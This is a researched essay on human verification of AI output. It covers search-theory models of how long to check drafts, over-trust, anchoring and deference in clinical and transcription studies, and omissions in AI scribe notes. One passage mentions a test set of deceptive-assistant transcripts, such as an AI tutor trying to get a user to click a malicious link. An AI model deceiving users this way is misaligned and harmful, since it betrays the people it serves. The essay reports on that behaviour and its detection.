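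Errors in a draft's structure can cancel the benefit of what it gets right. Before transcribing the Muruwari recordings, San and colleagues' annotators had to mark where each stretch of English or Muruwari began and ended. Doing this by hand took 85.5 minutes per recording, and correcting the software's attempt took 82.5. The software cut the speech at pauses, which often fell mid-sentence, so annotators had to merge some segments, split others and add missing ones. Software can help more with a related task, marking who spoke when. In a preliminary study of recorded meetings, *voxmap-studio* (2026) reports that this was slowest and least accurate without a machine draft.

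Word error rate can also leave out faults that editors have to fix. Miller, Jetté and Kokotov found in *Human–machine collaboration in transcription* that a lower word error rate did not always raise productivity at Rev, a transcription company whose more than 72,000 transcribers edit machine drafts. They point out that the measure may miss errors in punctuation, capitalization and number formatting. The Icelandic editors often complained about punctuation too, but Fong and colleagues found no sign that it added much to their editing time, so the errors that annoy editors may not be the ones that take longest to fix.

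### Where current systems stand

On clear recordings in widely spoken languages, speech recognition error rates are now far below the 30% threshold. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran ten systems on a professionally narrated German video and chose a typical transcript, which had a word error rate of 9.3%. The transcripts of Sponholz and colleagues' interviews, which included background noise and fast speech, had an average error rate of 17.4%. The student needed 2.3 hours to correct each hour of recording, while a textbook estimate for transcribing by hand is 5 to 10 hours. The student did not transcribe any interviews by hand for comparison, but the gap is large enough that the drafts almost certainly saved time.

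Error rates on harder recordings may still be above the threshold. In *Interaction Analysis by Humans and AI* (2025), Google's speech tool had character error rates of 17.5% on two-person conversations and 31% on group discussions. Word error rates are usually higher, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

Diarra and colleagues' transcribers needed 30 to 36 hours to correct machine drafts of one hour of recorded Bambara, compared with about 60 hours in an earlier project that started without drafts. The two projects used different software and divided the recordings differently, so the drafts may not explain the whole reduction. Most of the transcribers had studied written Bambara for less than three years, and Diarra and colleagues think the work was so slow mainly because it was hard to match sounds and dialects to the written language. A more accurate draft would not remove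 that difficulty.

A transcript worth editing may still have too many errors to use unedited. In a study by Kuhn and colleagues, deaf and hard-of-hearing people who watched a video found captions with a 5% error rate significantly easier to understand than captions with a 10% error rate. Groups of three volunteers who corrected the captions without pausing the video reduced the error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%.

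*Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) cites research in which language models' translations approach or surpass human quality when judged sentence by sentence. Most of these sentences should need little repair. But judging sentences separately can't show whether a translation uses two different words for the same technical term on different pages. An editor has to read the whole document to find that.

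## How much checking people do, and how much would pay

An editor's second reading of a long translation will turn up new inconsistencies, but probably fewer than the first. The formula for office tasks couldn't show whether the second reading is worth the time, because it treated the review time as fixed at 109 minutes. Lijo instead works out how long a person should check, using a theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

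### Checking as a search

Suppose someone is scanning the sea for an object and has no idea where it is. In each minute they have the same chance of spotting it if they haven't already. Lijo treats a defect in a draft in the same way. If the draft contains one, then:

- chance of finding the defect within *V* minutes = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find a defect. If *k* is 5 minutes, a person has a 63% chance of finding the defect in the first five minutes. The next five minutes add 23 percentage points to that chance, and the five after that add only 9.

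How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the share of drafts with a defect (*q*), the repair cost in minutes (*R*), and the time that an escaped defect costs later, whoever has to spend it (*c*). Finding a defect saves *c* − *R* minutes. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the next minute will turn up a defect is about *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*) ÷ *k*. Another minute of checking pays if that chance, multiplied by *c* − *R*, comes to more than one minute. Setting the two equal and solving for *V* gives:

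- best checking time = *k* × ln(*q* ÷ checking threshold)
- checking threshold = *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If the share of drafts with a defect is below the threshold, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, so the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is therefore 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

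| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Chance of finding a defect if there is one | Finished work with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

When 10% of drafts have a defect, checking is clearly worthwhile. If the person handed over every draft unread, defects would take up an average of 60 minutes per draft later on. Checking each draft for 12.3 minutes reduces the total to about 18 minutes, including the checking, repairs and the few defects missed. When 1% have a defect, the best policy is to check for 50 seconds, but this saves only about four seconds compared with not checking at all.

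### Why a better AI may not mean fewer escaped defects

The share of finished work with a defect is the same in the first three rows of the table. A better AI produces fewer defective drafts, but a person who knows this spends less time checking them, and the two effects cancel out. Improvements in the AI therefore make the work faster but no more accurate until the error rate falls below the threshold. The person then stops checking, and every further improvement reduces the number of defects left in the finished work.

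Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time, 11.5 minutes in this example, as long as checking is still worth the time at the lower rate. If the stakes are high enough, raising the share of defect-free drafts from 99% to 99.9% would therefore save as much checking time as raising it from 90% to 99%.

When defects are easier to find, fewer escape. If *k* fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, a person would check each draft for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and still let through half as many defects. At an error rate of 1%, the person would check for about two minutes, which is longer than before, because checking would now be worthwhile.

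This result assumes that the person is calibrated and gives full weight to the harm from escaped defects, even if it falls on someone else. It also assumes that each draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs always work, that the person decides in advance how long to check, and that the chance of finding a defect follows the exponential formula exactly. Lijo shows that the share of escaped defects is no longer constant if the formula has a different shape. If people stop checking at the first defect they find, slightly more defects escape with a better AI (0.84% when 2% of drafts are defective, compared with 0.60% when 30% are).

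The result does not hold when a person can finish checking for errors. An analyst who compares all nine figures in a brief with the published accounts will catch every wrong figure, whatever the AI's error rate. The result applies better to long reports or large code changes, where more reading can always turn up another error.

### Over-trust makes work faster and worse

Now suppose that 10% of drafts have a defect but the person believes that only 1% do. They will check each draft for 0.8 minutes, instead of the 12.3 minutes they would spend if they knew the true rate. Checking less and repairing fewer defects saves them about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of their finished work has a defect, ten times the share they would let through if they knew the true rate, and the extra defects cause a loss of about 46 minutes per draft. The net loss is about 33 minutes per draft, although anyone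 timing the person would see only the 12 minutes saved.

Overestimating the error rate wastes less time than underestimating it. A person who believes every draft has a defect, when 10% do, checks each one for almost 24 minutes. This wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, because the extra checking catches some defects. Someone unsure of the error rate is therefore better off guessing high.

The claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse requires fewer assumptions than the claim about better AI. It doesn't depend on the exponential formula, because expecting fewer defects never gives people more reason to check for another minute, however quickly they find defects. The size of the loss does depend on the formula. Both claims assume that people decide how long to check by weighing the time it takes against the defects they expect to find.

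The comparison is between an over-trusting person and a calibrated person who both use the AI, so it doesn't show how either would do compared with working alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants were faster and more often wrong with GPT-4 than without it. The consultants may have trusted it too much, but Lijo points out that a calibrated consultant with little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment would also have checked very little.

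A person who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. If they check *n* drafts thoroughly and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below 0.85%, they would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions using AI in place of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs like the one in the analyst example, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It could look up one line of the accounts at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each escaped error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs have an error.

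When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not in the gradual way the search model predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2% it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. Partial checks would have been useful. One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%, but Lijo estimates that the reviewer lost only a few minutes per draft by skipping them.

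To test over-trust, Lijo used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When the prompt gave that rate, no wrong figures remained in the finished briefs. When it gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Under the time values set in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes for missed errors. The reviewer missed errors only because it didn't check for them, since it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed one.

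In another set of reviews, adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified made little difference. The prompt still gave the 3% rate, and in 26 of 40 cases the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

This experiment does not test people. The prompt supplied the error rate and every cost, so the reviewer only had to do the arithmetic. People seldom know these numbers, and they might not do the arithmetic even if they knew them.

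### What people weigh when they decide whether to check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Some of those who didn't check gave reasons that resemble the terms of the formula: nothing important depended on the output (a low *c*), they trusted the AI (a low *q*), or checking would defeat the purpose of using a fast tool (a high *k*).

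People in the survey reported their own checking, and they may do less than they say. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the output with another source. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, but Kelley and colleagues note that this will not catch errors that look right.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against reward. In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so they could spot the error just by following the path with their eyes.

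Without the highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided. Explanations that were harder to follow, such as a written list of turns, helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a choice, often an unconscious one, rather than an inevitable bias, and that people choose differently when the effort or reward changes.

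The maze results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but weaker evidence of how well people check real drafts, because few mistakes in a report are as obvious as a path through a wall.

The effort of fixing a defect should matter too, since a defect that is tedious to fix is less worth finding. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

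Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. They also rejected fewer right figures, perhaps because some of them looked for a replacement and found that the original was correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Requiring more effort for corrections therefore increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, but didn't make the work worse overall. The overall result would be worse if accepting a wrong figure did more harm than rejecting a right one.

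A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no effect, unlike the payments in the maze studies. The bonus was only £0.75, and many workers may have thought they had no chance of winning it. Some errors were also hard to detect even with effort. Workers corrected 82% of figures with a typing mistake but only 31% of those with an error that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. The search formula assumes that a person who keeps looking will eventually find any defect, but they won't find one they can't recognize.

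### Who pays for an escaped defect

In the formula, *c* includes everyone's time, but the person checking may spend only a small part of it. Suppose an escaped defect takes up 600 minutes in total, including 60 for the person who let it through. Their personal threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. If 10% of drafts have a defect, they have no reason of their own to check, although checking would save about 42 minutes per draft once other people's time is included. So the colleague who spent 6 minutes on the company brief may not have misjudged the AI.

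People have more reason to check AI output when they are accountable for the result. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software practitioners described extra work to verify and justify AI output they would be accountable for. One went through results "line by line" for this reason and said AI had not made the work less mentally demanding.

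Deadlines reduce checking, because it takes time from more urgent work. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied people using AI at hackathons, where teams build software in a short time. Some participants who meant to check the AI's output said they couldn't always do it. Checking competed with building, debugging and presenting, and it seemed to be one of the first things they cut.

### How people judge an AI's error rate

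To check the right amount, people also need a reasonable idea of how often the AI is wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents each time it succeeded.

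The bidding rules encouraged honest answers. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price drawn rather than their own bid. The best strategy was therefore to bid exactly what the chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed nine times in ten and cared only about the average payoff would do best to bid 45 cents.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Read as expected success rates, these bids correspond to 54%, 48% and 42%, although participants had just seen the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The bids may have been low because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted they could do it well, or because many people dislike gambling. These reasons less easily explain why the average bid fell by only 6 cents when the observed success rate fell by 40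 points.

Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use the tool, not time spent checking its output. But if people's beliefs about drafts respond as weakly to the tool's quality as these bids imply, they will check drafts from good and bad tools for nearly the same time. With *k* at 5 minutes, the search formula gives about 8 more minutes of checking for a tool that fails half the time than for one that fails a tenth of the time. Someone with the beliefs implied by the bids would add only about one minute.

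In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who first saw three wrong figures treated later figures the same way as workers who first saw three correct ones. The diagram experiment may have turned out differently because its participants saw a summary of the tool's results, while the workers in Beck's experiment had to notice the early errors themselves. The workers' general attitudes to AI mattered more than early errors did. Among workers surveyed a week earlier, those with less favorable views of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct ones.

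### Knowing when to stop

A person writing a brief can usually tell when it is finished, but a person checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation, that this makes it hard to decide when to stop checking. Anyone who finds an error also has to check the correction. Feigh calls the time and mental effort of checking the "verification burden", citing a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

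In the search model, a person should stop checking when the chance that a defect remains has fallen to the checking threshold. If 10% of drafts have a defect and the other numbers are as before, someone who has found nothing reaches that point after about 13 minutes. But they need to know *q*, *k* and *c* to work this out, and *k* is especially hard to judge from experience, because someone who finds nothing can't tell whether the draft is clean or they are bad at spotting the kind of defect it contains.

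Feigh also cites a study in which seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. In the maze studies, however, the highlighted path helped most on the hardest puzzles. Both findings make sense if an explanation's usefulness depends on how easy it is to check. People can easily see when a highlighted path crosses a wall, whatever the size of the maze, but the reasoning behind a hard answer may be as difficult as the question.

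Checking can also feel unproductive when it usually finds nothing, and Feigh warns that people may gradually become less vigilant with automation that performs well. Some of this decline is sensible under the search model, because a reliable AI needs less checking. It becomes over-trust if people's checking falls faster than the error rate, and they may not notice, because they will also find fewer errors when they check less.

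The analyst can look up all nine figures in the brief, but this only catches wrong figures. If one of the companies has warned investors that its accounts may be unreliable, the brief should probably include that warning, and comparing the figures with the accounts won't show that it is missing.

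## How a wrong suggestion changes a person's judgment

A wrong figure can end up in a finished brief because the analyst checked too little, but an analyst who looks at the evidence can also settle on the AI's answer, or on one somewhere between it and the right answer. In several experiments, researchers have given people wrong suggestions and recorded how their answers changed, but fewer experiments can show why they changed.

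### Anchoring, skipped checking and deference

In the earlier example, a draft forecasts 12% growth. If the evidence supports 6% but the analyst still submits a forecast of about 12%, the reason could be anchoring, skipped checking or deference. In anchoring, the analyst worked through the evidence but stayed too close to the draft's figure. In skipped checking, the analyst never opened the company's reports, so they saw nothing that contradicted the draft. In deference, the analyst reached 6% but remembered that the AI's forecasts had usually been better than their own, and decided that its forecast probably reflected something they had missed.

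Deferring to a source that is usually right produces more right answers than wrong ones, so training people out of it could make their work worse. Anchoring, in which a number people have seen pulls their estimates towards it, is harder to defend because it happens even when the number is irrelevant. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974. Whether it is sensible to skip checking depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm an error would do.

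Anchoring, trust in the AI, and brief checking often occur together. Someone who trusts the AI has less reason to check its suggestion, and a brief check gives them little evidence to move their judgment away from it.

### Experiments that can tell them apart

The simplest method is to record the person's own answer before showing them the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

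- weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

An analyst who says 6%, sees 12% and changes to 9% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That may look like a strong bias, but it would be ideal if the analyst and the AI were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is:

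- best weight on the AI = (person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

The best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.2 if its errors are typically twice as large as the analyst's, and 0.8 if they are half as large. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk. Recording a person's first answer makes it possible to measure how far they moved, but not to tell whether they moved too far, because that depends on how the AI's errors compare with theirs.

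Varying the AI's error rate helps separate deference from anchoring. People who defer sensibly will move their answers less towards a source that is often wrong, whereas anchoring should shift their answers regardless of the source's record. Varying the stakes helps identify skipped checking, because people have more reason to check when a right answer is worth more to them.

Researchers can also vary whether people see the suggestion before or after forming their own judgment. Someone who only weighs their own view against the AI's should reach the same conclusion in either order. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Deference alone wouldn't explain this difference, so either the recommendation anchored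 them or they thought less about the case once they had an answer.

Eye tracking provides more direct evidence of skipped checking. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time when the AI had flagged nothing. So at least some readers seem to have missed cancers because they didn't look closely, rather than because they saw something and deferred to the AI. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.

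Wrong advice from people has the same effects. In another experiment that *Augmentation or erosion* covers, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

### The pull on pathologists' estimates

Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images without AI help. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and much less accurate on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

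The researchers then fitted each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). Having the AI helped overall, with the average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than their own. They gave it a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, the true figure is a little lower, and the AI's estimate is 40%. The fitted line for worse advice predicts a final estimate of about 27%. The expert has rejected most of the AI's suggested increase, but the sample now appears to meet the 25% minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. If the sample contains too little tumor DNA,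 the test may miss a mutation.

In 67 of 560 estimates, experts moved their estimate across the 25% line to the side the AI's estimate was on. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. So for the decision that depends on the 25% line, these changes did slightly more harm than good, although the AI made the estimates more accurate on average.

These results probably overstate the AI's influence, because nobody made a second estimate without seeing the AI's. People don't give exactly the same estimate twice, and someone whose first estimate was unusually bad will tend to do better on a second try. If the AI's estimate is near the truth, this improvement looks like movement towards the AI. The 0.74 is therefore probably too high, and some of the 67 changes might have happened without the AI. The 0.30 is harder to explain this way, because in those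 cases the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate.

Experts gave the AI a weight of 0.48 under the countdown, up from 0.41 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure rely on the AI to reduce mental effort. But the experts' unaided estimates were also worse under the countdown, which gave them good reason to rely on those estimates less. If an unhurried expert and the AI were equally accurate, the formula for the best weight would give the AI 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it, almost the same increase.

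The experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference.

Experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or, to a smaller extent, if they had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, though this may only be because agreeing with it made them feel confident.

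### Radiologists with a system that was wrong on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

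| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Dratsch expected the less experienced readers to do badly, but called the effect on the experts surprising in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced group was also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale.

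The experiment can't separate the three explanations. If a radiologist gets about one rating in five wrong even with good advice, ten correct suggestions in a row give them some reason to think the system is better than they are. But a system with a 20% error rate could plausibly get ten in a row right, so the radiologists had no strong evidence that they could stop checking. They spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on, which could mean they checked less, but people also get faster with practice.

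*Augmentation or erosion* objects that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. It concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The effect could be smaller in a clinic, because readers may take more care when a real patient could be harmed. It could also be larger, because a system that is wrong in 30% of cases gives people many chances to notice that it is unreliable, and they might follow a better system's rare mistakes more readily.

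The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much worse they did with a wrong suggestion than with none.

### Physicians who received wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with planted errors in three of six cases. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes for the cases and could choose whether to consult the chatbot's recommendations. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

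The flawed recommendations lowered physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If those cases were unaffected, the errors lowered the reasoning score in the other three by about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some physicians therefore never saw the errors, and the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

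The course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but there was no untrained group for comparison, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out. Deference is also a plausible explanation. In the other Pakistani trial, the language model alone outscored the physicians using it, so physicians would usually have gained by accepting its diagnosis over their own.

Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians saw a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these physicians' notes from the notes of physicians without the chatbot. There was also no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. These results make wholesale copying unlikely, but they don't rule out occasional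 harm, because a few wrong assessments that physicians accepted would hardly change the notes as a whole.

### Two suggested answers instead of one

In the experiments above, people usually did worse with wrong advice than with good advice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared wrong advice with no suggestion and found no harm on average. Their questions covered facts, science, logic, long stories and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. They kept only those on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Some online participants answered without suggestions, and others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

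On the 46 test questions the model had answered correctly on its own, the suggestions raised participants' accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%, a gain of 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%. That 5.3-point increase could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from a 2.2-point fall to a 12.7-point rise.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as over-reliance, and when the model was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted one of its suggestions. But the difference alone isn't evidence of harm, because copying the model would raise accuracy when it is right even if copying did no damage when it is wrong.

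Wrong suggestions did so little damage here for at least two reasons. First, participants without suggestions got only about one in five of these questions right, so they had few right answers to lose. The breast-screening readers, by contrast, found 71% of the cancers without AI. Second, "wrong" refers to the model's most frequent answer in 20 attempts, so one of the two suggestions could still be right. That is probably why people who adopted a suggestion in these cases were correct 22% of the time. The comparison group also had some access to AI, because its members could use AI tools to look things up as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

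To find out when suggestions helped, Xu and colleagues read the questions on which suggestions had made a difference or might have been expected to. On 33 questions, both suggestions were wrong and could have misled a majority of participants, but participants still reached the right answer on 18 of them. In many of these 18, a suggestion was close to the right answer and easy to check, so people could correct it instead of starting from nothing.

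On the other 15 questions, most people without suggestions were right, while most people with them were wrong. Some of these questions required a sense of humor or judging which films were similar. People may have been better than the model at these but trusted it anyway. Others were tedious, such as long logical expressions that a careful person could work through. Xu and colleagues think people used the wrong suggestions as a shortcut on these, which would mean they skipped checking.

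Correct suggestions helped most with questions about long stories. A reader who had missed a detail could go back and find it once they knew from a suggestion what to look for. The same happened with some transcripts of deceptive assistants, which people had judged harmless until the model flagged them as suspicious. The suggestions made checking easier because people no longer had to search the whole text.

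People also failed to use correct suggestions on 20 questions. In the science and logic questions among them, the correct answer was often the model's second suggestion, and Xu and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the first. A simpler explanation is that people may have assumed the model put the more likely answer first, since it had been asked for its two most likely answers. In that case, it was reasonable to defer to the first answer. Showing the same two answers in the opposite order to half the participants would help to show which explanation is right.

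### Splitting a question into subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried asking people for help with parts of a question. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. It passed the ones it was unsure of, about a fifth, to a person, then combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked when the parts were separate facts that someone could look up. On questions that required several searches, accuracy rose from 45% for people working without help to 55%. On questions about long stories, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model passed almost none of those subtasks to people, so people can't have contributed much to the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it rose from zero to 18%, which is two questions out of 11.

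Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 50% to 8%. Many of these questions require a person to consider several pieces of evidence together, and the model's overall answer was sometimes wrong even when its confidence in each part was high.

The method failed on every transcript in the deception test. In one, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person could have answered all ten correctly without affecting the result. The test had only a few transcripts, but the reason for the failure is clear enough that more would probably not change the conclusion.

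Subtasks produced no large gain on questions the model got right, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of less over-reliance. They attribute it to people answering subtasks without seeing the model's answers. However, they also describe the interface as displaying the model's answer to each subtask, so the explanation is doubtful.

### When a wrong suggestion is worse than none

A wrong suggestion harms a person who would have done better without it. If they would have been wrong anyway, it may do no harm, and one that is nearly right may even help. The danger is greatest when the person is usually right without help, the suggestion is plausible, and checking it takes about as much work as answering the question from scratch.

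Advice on a numerical estimate can be less accurate than the person's own answer and still improve it. Suppose the true figure is 30%, a pathologist would say 25%, and the AI says 40%. If the pathologist gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.3 and their own a weight of 0.7, the combined estimate is 29.5%, because the two errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. At that weight, an AI error on the opposite side of the truth can be more than five times as large as the pathologist's and still help. If the pathologist would have said 35%, the same advice raises the estimate to 36.5% and makes it worse. Errors can't partly cancel in this way in a yes-or-no diagnosis, which has no intermediate answers.

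Whether to use the AI at all is a different question, because the person can't tell in advance which suggestions will be wrong. Using it lowers accuracy overall when the share of wrong suggestions is above:

- break-even share = (accuracy with right suggestions − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with right suggestions − accuracy with wrong suggestions)

For the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the error rate above which the AI system would do more harm than good depends heavily on how accurate they would have been alone, which nobody measured. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, that error rate is about 33%. If they would have rated 75% correctly, it is only 8%. For the very experienced radiologists, who were better at resisting wrong suggestions, the corresponding error rates are 61% and 20%.

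Like the rough calculation for prescribing alerts, these thresholds assume that trust doesn't change with the error rate. If radiologists trust a system more because it is seldom wrong, they will catch fewer of its mistakes, and it will start to do harm at a lower error rate than the formula gives.

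## Which errors people notice in a draft

Whether people catch an AI's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. A doctor reading an AI's note about a visit will probably notice a drug the patient has never taken, but may not notice that the note leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned.

### What it takes to see an error

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot in California in which physicians assessed 356 drafts about their own patients. The paper's examples include some errors that are easy to see and others that are hard to see.

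Some errors contradict what the reader knows. One draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse was the one taking it. The doctor had just discussed this with the patient, so reading the sentence carefully should be enough to notice the mistake.

Invented details that fit the context are harder to spot. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Aspirin is a common treatment for pain, so a doctor who only checks whether the sentence makes sense will miss the error. To catch it, they have to compare the sentence with the plan they remember.

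An omission leaves nothing on the page to check against the conversation. One draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. To notice this, the doctor has to recall the conversation and check that each part is in the note. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, gives this as a reason omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

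How easy an error is to notice depends on the reader as well as the text. If a draft visit note lists a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, a colleague who reads the note a month later can't tell, because they weren't at the visit.

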